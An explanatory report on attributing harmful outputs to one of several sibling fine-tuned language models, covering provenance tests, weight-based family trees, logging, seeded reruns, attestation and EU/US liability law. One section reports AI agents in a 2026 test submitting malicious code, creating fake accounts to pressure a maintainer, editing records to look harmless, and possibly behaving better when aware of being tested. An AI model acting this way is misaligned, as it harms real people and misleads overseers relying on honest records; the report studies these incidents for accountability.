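*Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, by Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), describes a test of whether a model came from a single suspected parent. The investigator gives the suspected child and parent the same unfinished sentences and counts how often they produce the same first token, then does the same for the child and control models from other families. If the child agrees with the suspected parent significantly more often than with every control, the investigator concludes that it came from that parent.

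The researchers ran the test on more than 600 models. With 3,000 prompts, 90% to 95% of the matches it reported were correct, and it found 80% to 90% of the true ones. The candidate parents were all pretrained models, so these figures don't measure how accurate the test is when the candidate is a sibling.

The test's design suggests that a sibling can pass as a child. Suppose Alder-Service agrees with Alder-Code on 60% of 1,000 prompts and with the best control on 35%. That gap is about 11 standard errors, so Alder-Service would wrongly pass as a child of Alder-Code. Alder-Code would probably also pass as a child of Alder-Service, since the two models agree equally often whichever one the investigator calls the parent.

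A second version of the test reduces this risk by comparing several candidate parents at once. It picks the candidate with the highest agreement if its lead over every other candidate is significant. If Alder is on the list and agrees with Alder-Service on 70% of prompts, it beats Alder-Code by nearly five standard errors. If both models had been trained only lightly, the agreement rates might be 92% and 90%. That lead is too small to be significant with 1,000 prompts, so the test would not identify a parent. If Alder is private or missing from the list, Alder-Code could again be mistaken for the parent.

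On the larger of two sets of models, using 2,000 prompts instead of 500 raised the share of true parents found from 56% to 77%. But the share of reported matches that were correct fell from 95% to 92%, because the test began to detect similarities that didn't come from shared weights. The large and medium versions of GPT-2, for example, agreed on 64% of prompts, compared with an average of 33% for all pairs of pretrained models. Choosing prompts on which the candidates disagreed cut this to 16% and let Nikolić and colleagues match the test's usual accuracy with 500 prompts instead of 3,000.

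### Siblings and cousins in reconstructed trees

Ritch compared trees based on Spanner, the weight distance described earlier, with trees based on PhyloLM, using 117 models from 34 documented families. Several of the tests checked whether the distances among three models were in the right order, which random distances would be a third of the time.

| Test | Spanner (95% interval) | PhyloLM (95% interval) |
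|---|---|---|
| Siblings closer than cousins, within one family | 95% (74–100%) | 34% (18–100%) |
| Relatives closer to each other than to a model from another family | 96% (94–100%) | 71% (57–91%) |
| Two descendants each closer to their common ancestor than to each other | 75% (58–91%) | 68% (53–82%) |
| Complete families recovered, out of 49 | 35 (30–42) | 20 (13–28) |

The first row is the most relevant to siblings, and PhyloLM's result there is no better than chance. But the interval for that result runs from 18% to 100%, so the experiment is weak evidence of how PhyloLM would do on new families. The test used only 85 sets of three models, and many of the sets overlapped. On a different collection, with 332 sets, Spanner scored 91% and PhyloLM 89%.

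The last row is firmer evidence for weights. A family counts as recovered there only if one branch of the tree contains a model and all its documented descendants, and nothing else. Spanner still missed 14 of the 49 families. Heavy further training may be one reason, because it pushes distances towards their maximum, where small errors can change their order.

### Checking the hub's labels

Ritch then used Spanner to check 101 parent labels on Hugging Face. Two models were as far from their listed parents as unrelated models would be. One was a Llama with 0.5 billion weights, whose listed parent has 1 billion weights. That label may still be right, because Spanner can miss a real relationship when a model has been cut down and retrained.

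In other cases the listed parent was a relative, but another model was much closer:

| Model | Distance to listed parent | Distance to closest match |
|---|---|---|
| FRPO (eight training runs) | 0.287 (Qwen3-1.7B) | 0.003–0.004 (Qwen3-1.7B-Base) |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Thinking-Distil | 0.062 (Disctil-Qwen3-1.7B) | 0.004 (Qwen3-1.7B) |
| Dualmind-Qwen-1.7B-Thinking | 0.063 (DualMinded-Qwen3-1.7B) | 0.005 (Qwen3-1.7B-Thinking-Distil) |
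| Qwen3-1.7B-Base-pruned-medium | 1.056 (Qwen3-1.7B-Base) | 1.034 (Qwen3-1.7B) |

A model's page can list a sibling as its parent. The pages for the FRPO models list Qwen3-1.7B, the instruction-tuned version, as the parent, but the models' weights are almost identical to those of the base from which Qwen made that version. If the FRPO models came from that base, they are siblings of Qwen3-1.7B, and an investigator who trusted the label would mistake them for its children.

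For the last model in the table, the two Spanner distances are close because someone deleted part of the network. A direct comparison is clearer because the remaining weights differ by 0.1% from Qwen3-1.7B and by 9.7% from Qwen3-1.7B-Base.

Ritch calls these labels impossible to verify, not definitely wrong. Ritch also doesn't present the 101 labels as a random sample, so two contradictions don't mean that 2% of the hub's labels are wrong. For a larger audit, Ritch estimates that comparing 1,000 models with eight billion weights each would take about 17 hours and cost $30, not counting download time. Comparing all 441,895 text-generation models would involve about 98 billion pairs and take three years at a millisecond per pair, so an auditor would need to sort the models into rough families first.

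### What breaks a tree

Merges distort a family tree the most because a tree gives each model only one parent. Suppose Alder-Service and Alder-Code are each one unit from Alder, in perpendicular directions. Alder-Merge, their average, is then about 0.71 units from all three. The shortest tree links the other three models to Alder-Merge, so Alder-Service and Alder-Code look like its children when they are actually its parents.

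In a small experiment, Horwitz and colleagues identified both parents of every merge they tested. However, they had merged unrelated image classifiers, whose weights point in very different directions. When the merged models are siblings, the investigator has to subtract the shared base weights first, as modelDNA does.

A missing generation can also distort the tree. TRACE assumes that the investigator has every model in the family, but a company may never publish an intermediate version. If Alder-Code is missing from the worked example above, the correct tree, which puts Alder-Code 2 and Alder-Docs on separate branches below Alder, ties for the top score with one that makes Alder-Docs a child of Alder-Code 2.

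A family tree built from weights can't show distillation, and outputs may not reveal it either. Among seven sets of models that Ritch checked with PhyloLM, the median distance to the teacher was 0.99 from the student and 0.80 from the student's original base, so training on the teacher's answers had not clearly brought the student closer. With so few sets, both medians are very uncertain.

Re-uploads also obscure where a model came from. The pruned Qwen model in the table is an exact copy of another upload, and only the copy has "Base" in its name. Matching file hashes can reveal such copies, but they don't show which upload came first. Originals can also disappear. The developer's version of MPT-7B was no longer on Hugging Face when Ritch needed it, so Ritch used a copy from another account.

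### Why the right family is not enough

Even a perfect tree only shows how models are related. If an investigator has a weight file that clearly descends from Alder but matches none of its known children, the tree can help place the file but can't identify who made it. If the investigator has only a harmful answer, the tree can't show which sibling produced it.

A family tree can still shorten the list of candidates. Black Forest Labs' base models average nearly 2,300 derivatives each, so identifying the right base reduces 3.27 million candidates by a factor of about 1,400. If the candidates are equally likely at the start, this reduction lowers the evidence needed in the earlier likelihood-ratio calculation from 19.6 nats to 12.3.

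But the models that the tree rules out are mostly easy to tell apart anyway. Unrelated models often differ so much that a few dozen tokens could separate them. The remaining siblings may differ by as little as 0.001 nats per token, so 12.3 nats would still take about 12,300 tokens of text. In an incident, the tree is more useful after an investigator has traced a fault to Alder, because it shows which other models may have inherited the fault and need checking.

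## Disputes and incidents in which a model had to be identified

The best-known public disputes about a model's origin have been about which family it belongs to. In the incidents below, the organisation involved ran the models itself, so nobody had to tell siblings apart by their weights or text. These incidents still show which records an investigator would need if the candidates were siblings.

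### Disputes over origin

In July 2025, a group publishing as the Honest AGI Community accused Huawei of building its Pangu Pro MoE model by upcycling Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Upcycling turns an existing model into a "mixture of experts", which uses only some of its weights for each token.

The evidence was the attention curves described earlier. Yoon and colleagues, who wrote the group's paper, found correlations between the two models of 0.867 to 0.973 for the four kinds of attention matrix. The average was 0.927, compared with 0.3 to 0.7 for most pairs of models. The curves for the matrices that process each token separately were also very similar. As a check, the group examined a Qwen model documented as upcycled from a smaller one, and its curves still resembled the smaller model's.

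Huawei denied the accusation. According to Bin Adil and Aamir, people argued for days about the figure of 0.927 before anyone compared it with the range for unrelated models. The group's analysis went offline, and no neutral party could rerun it. Chen, Shang and Liu found that some independently trained models also score above 0.9, so 0.927 is weak evidence by itself, and the dispute is still unresolved.

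Yoon and colleagues found nearly identical curves in two reasoning models that different groups had fine-tuned from Qwen2.5-7B. So even if the curves had proven a link between Huawei's model and the Qwen2.5-14B family, they could not have shown whether Huawei started from the base model or from one of its fine-tunes.

Two disputes from 2024 had clearer outcomes. Bin Adil and Aamir report that the Llama3-V project was largely copied from another model, MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5. Reflection-70B's promoters marketed it as a breakthrough fine-tune until volunteers compared its weights with other models' and found that the claims didn't hold up. Reflection-70B is closer to the sibling question because it was supposed to be a fine-tune, but the dispute was about whether the model was what its promoters said, not which of several siblings had produced an output.

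Outsiders did the analysis in all three cases. Bin Adil and Aamir call the investigations ad hoc because each depended on someone with the right skills having free time. An outsider investigating a harmful answer from a private service would not have the weights to compare.

### Grok's changed instructions

In three incidents in 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok answered users of the social network X under a modified system prompt. Chauvin and colleagues report that xAI blamed rogue employees for two of the changes and a bad update for the third. xAI had the records that could confirm this explanation.

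If xAI's account is right, comparing Grok's weights before and after each incident would have revealed nothing useful. Log-probability tracking might have shown when the service changed, but not why. An investigator with the old and new prompts could run the same model with each and see whether the bad behaviour appeared only with the new one.

The same problem can arise with siblings. If the retailer adds a bad instruction to Alder-Service's system prompt, the investigator may correctly identify Alder-Service as the source of a harmful answer but be wrong about the cause. Replacing Alder-Service with Alder-Code under the same prompt might not prevent more harmful answers.

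### The AI Security Institute's July 2026 incident

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests what advanced models can do, including in cyberattacks. On 28 July 2026, its security team noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, researchers had run a cybersecurity exercise 122 times with seven models, leaving internet access on and the developers' cyber filters off. In ten runs, an agent had acted against real people or organisations.

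In the most serious case, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to an open-source project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

AISI had started every run itself and had the transcripts, so it could assign each action to a model. It counted 19 unsanctioned actions, 17 from Mythos 5 and two from a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Finding the actions was harder and took automated scanning and expert reading. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that AISI also scanned around 40,000 older transcripts for similar behaviour.

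The traces on GitHub, the site that hosted the project, would have been much less reliable than the transcripts. One agent left public messages there offering to work with other agents on the same challenge. It also left instructions for reusing its accounts, which later agents found and used. When someone challenged the malicious code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. An outsider working only from GitHub could have mistaken several agents for one and relied on the altered record.

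Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs. OpenAI's model did so in one run. If AISI had lost its records and blamed all ten runs on Mythos 5 because it misbehaved more often, it would have been right about nine and wrongly blamed Anthropic for the other.

It is unclear whether Mythos 5 has siblings in the sense used here. iTnews calls Fable 5, Anthropic's generally available model, a "sibling" of Mythos 5, and says that Mythos 5 lacks the safety classifiers built into Fable 5. In its published test results, Anthropic applies one finding about Mythos 5 to Fable 5 "by extension". Neither statement establishes that the two models share weights. If they do, and differ only in their classifiers, their weights would have the same hash, so identifying the model would require a log of which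 classifiers were on.

Investigators can identify a model from transcripts only if they search the right ones. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems after a misconfiguration connected their tests to the internet. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three cases. It later found the fourth in a set of transcripts that the search had missed. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed possible signs of internet access, and found no other case as serious.

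The fourth case involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. An outside investigator would probably have had no copy of that version for comparison, so realistically only someone with access to Anthropic's internal records could have identified it.

### What a replay can show

AISI researchers later replayed the Mythos 5 attack in simulation (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*). They summarised the transcript up to the point where the model was about to submit the malicious code, then edited the summary, for example by adding evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. A model resumed the task from the edited summary for up to 50 turns, while other software simulated the internet. The researchers also asked the model directly whether an attack would harm a real person.

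With 16 such edits, Mythos 5 attacked in every sample. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. Six of the seven models compared frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that an attack would cause real harm. The six were Mythos 5, Mythos 5.1, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 from Anthropic, and GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol from OpenAI.

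A replay estimates how often a given model attacks in a given situation, but an investigator who has lost the records needs the probability that a given model was responsible for a particular attack. If Alder-Code attacked every time in a replay and Alder-Service attacked 80% of the time, the likelihood ratio would be only 1.25 in favour of Alder-Code, so even odds would become 5 to 4.

The replays also started from Mythos 5's own work, so they show only whether another model would continue a plan that Mythos 5 had begun, which is easier than coming up with the plan. Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for treating the maintainer as simulated, such as that the project contained a file of instructions for AI coding tools. The other models did so less often, but they all gave some invalid reasons when the researchers asked whether the maintainer was real.

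A model that behaves well in a replay of an incident may still have caused it. The seventh model, Opus 5.5, produced no attacks for the researchers to analyse, but they suspect this was partly because it more often recognised that it might be in a test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or awareness of being tested explains the newer models' behaviour. If awareness is the reason, a model could behave well in the replay after behaving badly in the original situation.

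### Records that identify the responsible sibling

The most direct way to identify the sibling behind an answer is a record that the operator made when the model produced it. The record needs several parts:

| Record | What it helps establish |
|---|---|
| Exact request and response, with the time | Whether the service produced the disputed text |
| Routing decision | Which model received the request, if one product uses several |
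| Hashes of the base weights and of each adapter, with the adapter's strength | Which weights the server used |
| Full system prompt, message format and any retrieved documents | Whether something other than the weights caused the answer |
| Sampling settings and random seed | How to reproduce the choice of tokens |
| Software version and type of chip | Which arithmetic a rerun has to match |

A product name can't replace the hashes, because the operator may serve new weights under the same name. The AISI incident is also a reason to keep the record where the model can't edit it.

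One record per server is not enough either, because a server can switch adapters between requests. In *Co-occurrence Patterns of LoRA Adapters in Production Diffusion Model Inference Services*, Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2026) studied 24 days of data from Alibaba's commercial image service, covering a period in late 2024. Of 68,195 processing records, 22.3% loaded at least one adapter. About 7% of those (1,090, or 1.6% of all records) loaded more than one, with a maximum of six.

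If a request loads two adapters with strengths $s_1$ and $s_2$, the model in effect uses the weights

$$W + s_1B_1A_1 + s_2B_2A_2$$

Each combination behaves like a different sibling, even though no file for it may exist. The 874 adapters in the data could form 381,501 pairs, without counting variations in strength. Most of those pairs would never be used, but an investigator with only a list of adapter files could not tell which pair had made a particular image.

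The published data store the parts of a record in two separate files. One lists the adapters and their strengths but has no times, while the other has times and the number of adapters but doesn't identify them. The files can't be reliably linked because their rows don't correspond and they use different anonymous names for the base models. Someone who knew when the service had made a harmful image could not use these files to find the adapters. The files were prepared for researchers, so Alibaba's internal records may not have this gap.

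### Rerunning a logged answer with the same seed

A log can be wrong, so an investigator should check it against the answer. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to do this by reproducing the service's random choices.

Many services pick each token by giving every possible token a score $\ell_i$, adding random noise $g_i$ multiplied by the temperature $T$, and taking the highest total. The noise comes from a random seed, so anyone with the seed can generate it again. The examiner feeds the logged prompt and answer into a trusted copy of the model and, at each position, finds the token $\hat t$ that the copy would have picked. If the log contains token $t^*$ there, the Token-DiFR score is

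$$\delta = (\ell_{\hat t} + Tg_{\hat t}) - (\ell_{t^*} + Tg_{t^*})$$

The score is zero if the tokens match. Otherwise it measures how far the logged token was from being selected. The examiner caps very large values and averages the scores over many tokens.

Suppose Alder-Service gives "refund" a score of 2.0 and "return" 1.9, while Alder-Code gives them 2.0 and 1.7. At a temperature of 1, the seed adds 0.3 to "refund" and 0.5 to "return". Alder-Service would pick "return", by 2.4 to 2.3, and Alder-Code would pick "refund", by 2.3 to 2.2. If the logged word is "return", its Token-DiFR score is 0 under Alder-Service and 0.1 under Alder-Code.

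Karvonen and colleagues tested Token-DiFR on Llama 3.1 8B and two Qwen3 models. They changed the precision of the weights or of the model's working memory, the temperature, the seed, or the code that picks tokens. Token-DiFR detected 4-bit quantization with an AUROC above 0.999 from 300 tokens, but typically needed 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect lower precision in the working memory.

None of the test configurations was a fine-tune, so the experiments don't establish how well the method separates siblings. The researchers tested whether a service had departed from one known configuration. They did not try to choose among several siblings, which would require computing the score under each one and picking the lowest.

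In principle, knowing the seed should greatly reduce the number of tokens needed to tell siblings apart. In the earlier pair, one sibling gives two words equal probability and the other gives them 52.2% and 47.8%. With the same noise, they pick different words 2.2% of the time. If every position were like this and the arithmetic matched exactly, the right sibling would have no mismatches, and the wrong one would have a 99% chance of at least one within about 210 tokens. Without the seed, comparing token probabilities took 10,800 tokens to reach similar reliability.

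Exact arithmetic is hard to achieve. In Karvonen and colleagues' experiments, up to 2% of tokens did not match even when an honest provider and the examiner used the same configuration. The two siblings in the example disagree about as often, so the examiner would need more text, and how much more is unknown.

A missing seed interferes with identification more than small differences in arithmetic do. For Llama 3.1 8B, the average score was 0.51 with the right model and the wrong seed, but only 0.04 with a 4-bit copy and the right seed. An examiner who doesn't have the seed can use ordinary token probabilities instead, but detecting changes such as quantization then takes five to ten times as much text. At temperature zero the service adds no noise, so the examiner doesn't need a seed.

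A log that contains only the user's words could lead an investigator to rule out the right model, because the exact message format and system prompt also affect the output. Karvonen and colleagues compared five public services that offered Llama 3.1 8B with their own reference copy, and three diverged more than the others. Two of those three used an older message format and system prompt, which probably explains much of the difference.

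The researchers' second method, Activation-DiFR, has the service save a compressed version of the model's internal activations as it writes. The examiner reruns the text and measures the distance between the saved values and the new ones. The method needs no seed and detected 4-bit quantization from two tokens. It might suit siblings well, because their activations can differ even where they pick the same token, but the tests again included no fine-tunes. A dishonest operator could also cheat by taking text from anywhere, running it through the claimed model and saving activations that match perfectly.

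Both methods require the candidate weights. If Alder-Service is private, only the retailer and any examiner it gives access to can run the check.

### What signing and attestation prove

The retailer hashes Alder-Service's weights and digitally signs the hash with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. A valid signature proves that the holder of the private key signed exactly that file. It doesn't prove that the signer trained the model, since anyone can sign a copy. Quantizing the weights produces a new file, which the signature doesn't cover.

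Signing also doesn't show which file a server used, but hardware attestation can help. A secure part of the processor hashes the software the machine loads and signs the hash with a key protected by the chip. Someone elsewhere can then check that a genuine chip was running a particular program.

That check identifies a sibling only if the program also hashes the base weights and adapters, and the signed statement includes those hashes. If the server has several adapters in memory, the hashes show only which siblings were available. The program can link an answer to one sibling only by signing a statement that covers the request, the answer, and the hashes of the weights it used. Attestation also depends on the security of the chip and the correctness of the program.

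Zero-knowledge proofs can prove that a computation used particular weights without revealing those weights or requiring trust in the hardware, but they are far too slow for routine logging. Karvonen and colleagues cite an estimate that one system would need about 18 days to prove a 2,000-token answer from a 13-billion-weight model, plus about 23 days of preparation.

### One investigation, with and without logs

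Suppose a hosting company serves Alder-Service, Alder-Code and Alder-Legal as three adapters on one copy of Alder. A customer asks a retailer's chatbot how to clean a drain, and the chatbot recommends mixing two products that together give off a toxic gas. The customer keeps a screenshot of the 400-token answer. The retailer says its chatbot runs Alder-Service.

With complete logs, the investigation could go as follows:

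1. The investigator searches the logs for the text in the screenshot and finds one matching response.
2. The routing record shows that Alder-Service was overloaded, so the host sent the request to Alder-Legal.
3. The adapter hash in the record matches a file that the law firm signed, and the server loaded no other adapter for that request.
4. The investigator reruns the answer under all three siblings with the logged prompt, settings and seed, on the same kind of chip. All 400 tokens match under Alder-Legal, while 31 differ under Alder-Service and 38 under Alder-Code.
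5. The investigator asks Alder-Legal the same question many times, with and without the retailer's system prompt, to find out whether the prompt made the dangerous advice more likely.

The rerun in step 4 checks the routing record. If every token had matched under Alder-Service instead, the investigator would have reason to think the record was wrong. Step 5 is a replay, which is useful here because the investigator already knows which model answered.

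Suppose the host kept no logs. The investigator takes the starting probabilities from each sibling's share of requests in the host's bills, which is 70% for Alder-Service, 20% for Alder-Code and 10% for Alder-Legal. The investigator then guesses the system prompt and computes the probability of the answer under each sibling. If the siblings differ by 0.001 nats per token, a 400-token answer is on average about 1.5 times as probable under Alder-Legal as under each of the others. This raises the probability of Alder-Legal from 10% to 14%, but Alder-Service is still by far the most likely source at 67%.

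If the siblings differed by 0.03 nats per token, the text would provide 12 nats of evidence on average, a likelihood ratio of about 160,000 to 1, which could be enough to identify Alder-Legal. But if the guessed prompt is wrong, a ratio that large could favor the wrong sibling.

The investigator could instead replay the customer's question 100 times on each sibling. Suppose Alder-Service gives the dangerous advice twice, Alder-Code once and Alder-Legal six times. Combined with the shares of traffic, those rates give Alder-Service a probability of 64%, Alder-Legal 27% and Alder-Code 9%. The investigator can't multiply these results by the earlier likelihood ratios, because the probability of the full answer already reflects how readily each model gives that advice.

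These percentages also assume that the screenshot is genuine and that one of the three adapters wrote the answer alone. From the remaining evidence, the investigator would wrongly name Alder-Service as the most likely source.

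## Proof of identity in liability cases

The customer in the drain example may have to prove which model wrote the dangerous advice, who made or changed that model, and whether the defect came from Alder or from later fine-tuning. Logs or an analysis of the text may identify the model, and contracts, signatures and release records may help identify its maker. An examiner has to test the parent and the siblings to trace the defect, and the result may remove the need to know which sibling answered.

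### Where the defect came from

Suppose an examiner puts the customer's question to Alder and its three fine-tunes 1,000 times each and counts how often each one recommends the toxic mixture. The counts could follow any of these patterns:

| Model | Alder has the defect | Only Alder-Legal has it | Fine-tuning removed a safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 50 | 1 | 1 |
| Alder-Service | 52 | 1 | 48 |
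| Alder-Code | 47 | 2 | 55 |
| Alder-Legal | 51 | 60 | 51 |

If Alder has the defect, all four models give the advice about 5% of the time and differ no more than chance would produce. The customer could bring a claim against Alder's maker without knowing which sibling answered. Naming Alder-Legal, even correctly, could make matters worse if the host then sent its traffic to Alder-Service, which is just as dangerous.

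If only Alder-Legal has the defect, the case depends on showing that Alder-Legal wrote the answer, and Alder's maker and the other developers have a good defence.

In the last column, the siblings behave just as they would with an inherited defect, but Alder itself is safe. An examiner who tested only the siblings would wrongly trace the defect to Alder. Fine-tuning can introduce such a defect by accident. Qi, Zeng and colleagues showed in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (2023) that training on harmless data can weaken a model's refusals. If Alder only continues text and has never been trained to answer questions, the examiner may first need to give it some neutral training in conversation for a fair comparison.

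### The EU's product liability rules

*Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (European Parliament and Council, 2024) makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products whether or not they were careless. It covers death, injury, and damage to a private individual's property or data, so it does not apply to a licence dispute between two companies. According to its recitals (the explanatory paragraphs before the articles), software is a product even when customers use it over the internet, and AI developers count as manufacturers.

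The Directive applies to products that first reach the EU market on or after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to pass matching national laws. The original wording, which the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* repeats, was "after 9 December". This left products released that day under neither the new law nor the 1985 law it replaces. A correction in May 2026 fixed this. The 1985 law still governs older products. If Alder-Code came out in 2025 and Alder-Code 2 comes out in 2027, identifying the sibling may therefore decide which law applies.

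A company that sells a chatbot under its own name counts as the chatbot's manufacturer and is liable for any defective component it integrated or allowed someone else to integrate. The customer could therefore sue the retailer without proving which sibling was running. But in the drain example, the host sent the request to Alder-Legal because Alder-Service was overloaded. If the retailer had never agreed to that, it could argue that Alder-Legal was outside its control, and it would matter again which sibling was running.

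The retailer could also argue that advice isn't a product. The new Directive's recitals exclude information from what counts as a product. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice held in *Krone*, under the 1985 law, that wrong health advice printed in a newspaper did not make the newspaper defective. The customer would answer that the defect lies in the software that produced the advice. The new Directive doesn't expressly settle the point.

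Tracing the defect to Alder doesn't always give the customer someone else to sue. The Directive excludes free and open-source software that its developer supplies outside commercial activity. If a charity had released Alder on those terms, a retailer that built it into a commercial chatbot would be liable for Alder's defects and the charity would not.

### Disclosure and presumptions

The EU Product Liability Directive requires a defendant to disclose the relevant evidence it holds once the claimant has presented enough evidence to make the claim plausible. The court limits disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and it can protect trade secrets. According to the recitals, the defendant may have to create new documents by compiling the evidence it has. A customer could ask for the matching log entry and the adapter hashes. It is less clear whether a court would order a retailer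 to let the customer's expert run the weights.

These rules apply to the parties and leave disclosure by third parties to national law, so a customer who sues only the retailer may have trouble getting the host's routing records.

The claimant has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but a court must presume some of this in certain circumstances:

- It presumes a defect if the defendant fails to disclose evidence as required, if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage.
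- It presumes the causal link if the product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect.
- It presumes either or both if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or the link is likely.

The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions. The recitals make the complexity rule fairly generous to claimants in AI cases, since they don't have to explain how the system works to show that proof is too difficult. The recitals also treat a product as breaking a safety rule if it lacks logging that the law requires.

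None of the presumptions expressly covers whose product it was. A claimant could argue that the "causal link" includes this, because a defect in Alder-Legal can't have caused the harm unless Alder-Legal gave the answer. A defendant would reply that the court must identify the product before it can presume anything about a defect.

Other provisions help when the maker is unknown. The three-year limit for starting a case begins only when the injured person knows, or should know, about the damage, the defect and the identity of a liable company, though a separate ten-year limit usually runs from the product's release. If nobody can identify a liable company in the EU, a distributor becomes liable if it doesn't name one, or its own supplier, within one month of the customer's request. This could make a reseller liable if it offers an unnamed model and can't tell the customer where it came from.

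A shared parent might also help prove the defect. The recitals allow a court to find a product defective because it belongs to the same production series as one already proven defective. Two copies of Alder-Legal would easily fit that description. It is debatable whether Alder-Legal and Alder-Service do, but the case is much stronger if tests show that both inherited the same fault.

### Changing someone else's model

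Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then supplies it commercially, becomes a manufacturer of the modified product. Product-safety law may define what counts as substantial. If it sets no threshold, the change must both alter the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the original risk assessment did not foresee, and create a new hazard, change the existing one or raise the level of risk. The law firm behind Alder-Legal could argue that Alder's maker had foreseen legal uses, but this would help little if the firm sold the model under its own name, because that could make it a manufacturer anyway.

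The modifier is not liable if they prove that the defect relates to a part of the product that the modification did not affect. Test results like those in the table's first column would support this defence, but a "part" is harder to identify in a neural network than in a car, because full fine-tuning can change every weight and even a LoRA adapter influences the whole calculation. The Directive does not specify whether inherited behaviour counts as an unaffected part.

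Alder's maker has a defence of its own if the defect probably did not exist when it released Alder, as in the second column. It loses that defence if the defect comes from a substantial modification within its control, which includes a change it authorised or consented to. According to the recitals, a manufacturer doesn't consent to an integration merely by making it technically possible. An open licence that expressly permits fine-tuning goes further, so a claimant could argue that it amounts to consent.

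If both the law firm and Alder's maker are liable for the same damage, the customer can recover the full amount from either, and whoever pays can then pursue the other under national law. This joint liability applies only to companies that are each already liable, so it doesn't make the makers of Alder-Service and Alder-Legal share the cost when only one of their models answered and nobody knows which.

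### When a fine-tuner is a provider under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act places separate duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose model, such as keeping technical documentation and publishing a summary of the training data. In its July 2025 guidelines, the European Commission (2025) considers a fine-tuner a provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its rough test is whether the fine-tuning used more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

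If Alder's maker trained it on 6 trillion tokens, the software firm would have to fine-tune all of Alder's weights on more than 2 trillion tokens to exceed that threshold. Training an adapter on 10 million tokens would use very roughly a 200,000th of the required computing power. If the fine-tuner can't find out or estimate how much computing power the original training used, the threshold is a third of $10^{25}$ operations for models that pose systemic risk and a third of $10^{23}$ for others. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications may meet the threshold at present.

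The European Commission's *General FAQ* adds that a fine-tuner who does qualify as a provider has to document only the modification and its new training data. It also says the guidelines are not binding and apply only to the AI Act. A small fine-tune can therefore make the law firm a manufacturer under the Product Liability Directive without making it a provider under the AI Act.

The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. Most fine-tuners are not providers under the Act, however, so an investigator will often have documentation for Alder but not for the models fine-tuned from it.

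### One wrongdoer among several

In the United States, an injured person normally has to prove that a particular defendant's conduct or product caused the harm. California's Supreme Court has made two well-known exceptions.

In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters carelessly fired in the direction of a third and a pellet hit him in the eye. He could not show whose gun it came from. The court shifted the burden of proof to the hunters, so each was liable unless he could show that the other had fired the shot.

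*Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980) concerned DES, a drug that around 200 companies had made to the same formula. Women whose mothers had taken it developed cancer many years later and often could not identify the company that had supplied it. The court allowed a claimant to sue the makers of a substantial share of the drug and held each liable for its share of the market, unless that company proved it could not have supplied the dose. It refused to extend *Summers*, where everyone who could have caused the injury was a defendant. Courts in other states, including Illinois and Iowa, rejected market-share liability even for DES.

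One could argue that either case applies to sibling models, but the law is unsettled. *Summers* fits the drain example poorly because both hunters in that case fired, while only one model answered the customer. The developers of the other two models may not have been careless towards the customer. A claimant would have to show that releasing each model was itself wrongful.

*Sindell* fits better if every sibling inherited the same defect, because the models are then interchangeable with respect to that defect. The court could divide the damages by each model's share of the host's traffic. With shares of 70%, 20% and 10%, an award of $100,000 would cost the makers of Alder-Service, Alder-Code and Alder-Legal $70,000, $20,000 and $10,000. But a customer who can prove that the defect came from Alder can usually pursue Alder's maker directly, so market shares would matter mainly when that company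 is bankrupt or out of reach. If the defect arose in a single fine-tune, the siblings are not interchangeable and the comparison with DES no longer holds.

The strongest policy reason for shifting the burden of proof to operators is that they control the logs. An operator that has to prove its model did not produce the answer has a reason to keep good records. This argument is much weaker for someone who uploaded an adapter to Hugging Face and has no record of who ran it, because that person could be innocent and unable to prove it.

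### US rules on expert evidence

A claimant who relies on a statistical match will usually need an expert witness. Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires the party calling the expert to show that, more likely than not, the testimony will help the judge or jury, it rests on sufficient facts or data, it comes from reliable methods, and the expert has applied those methods reliably to the case. Furman's *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026) explains that a 2023 amendment spelled out this standard because many courts had treated these requirements as questions for the jury.

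In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court suggested that judges assessing a scientific method consider its testing, peer review, known or potential error rate, standards for carrying it out, and acceptance among specialists. Many published attribution methods could do fairly well on these factors. For sibling models, the harder requirement is applying the method reliably. A test that separates Llama models from Qwen models may be sound but unsuitable for telling Alder-Service from Alder-Legal.

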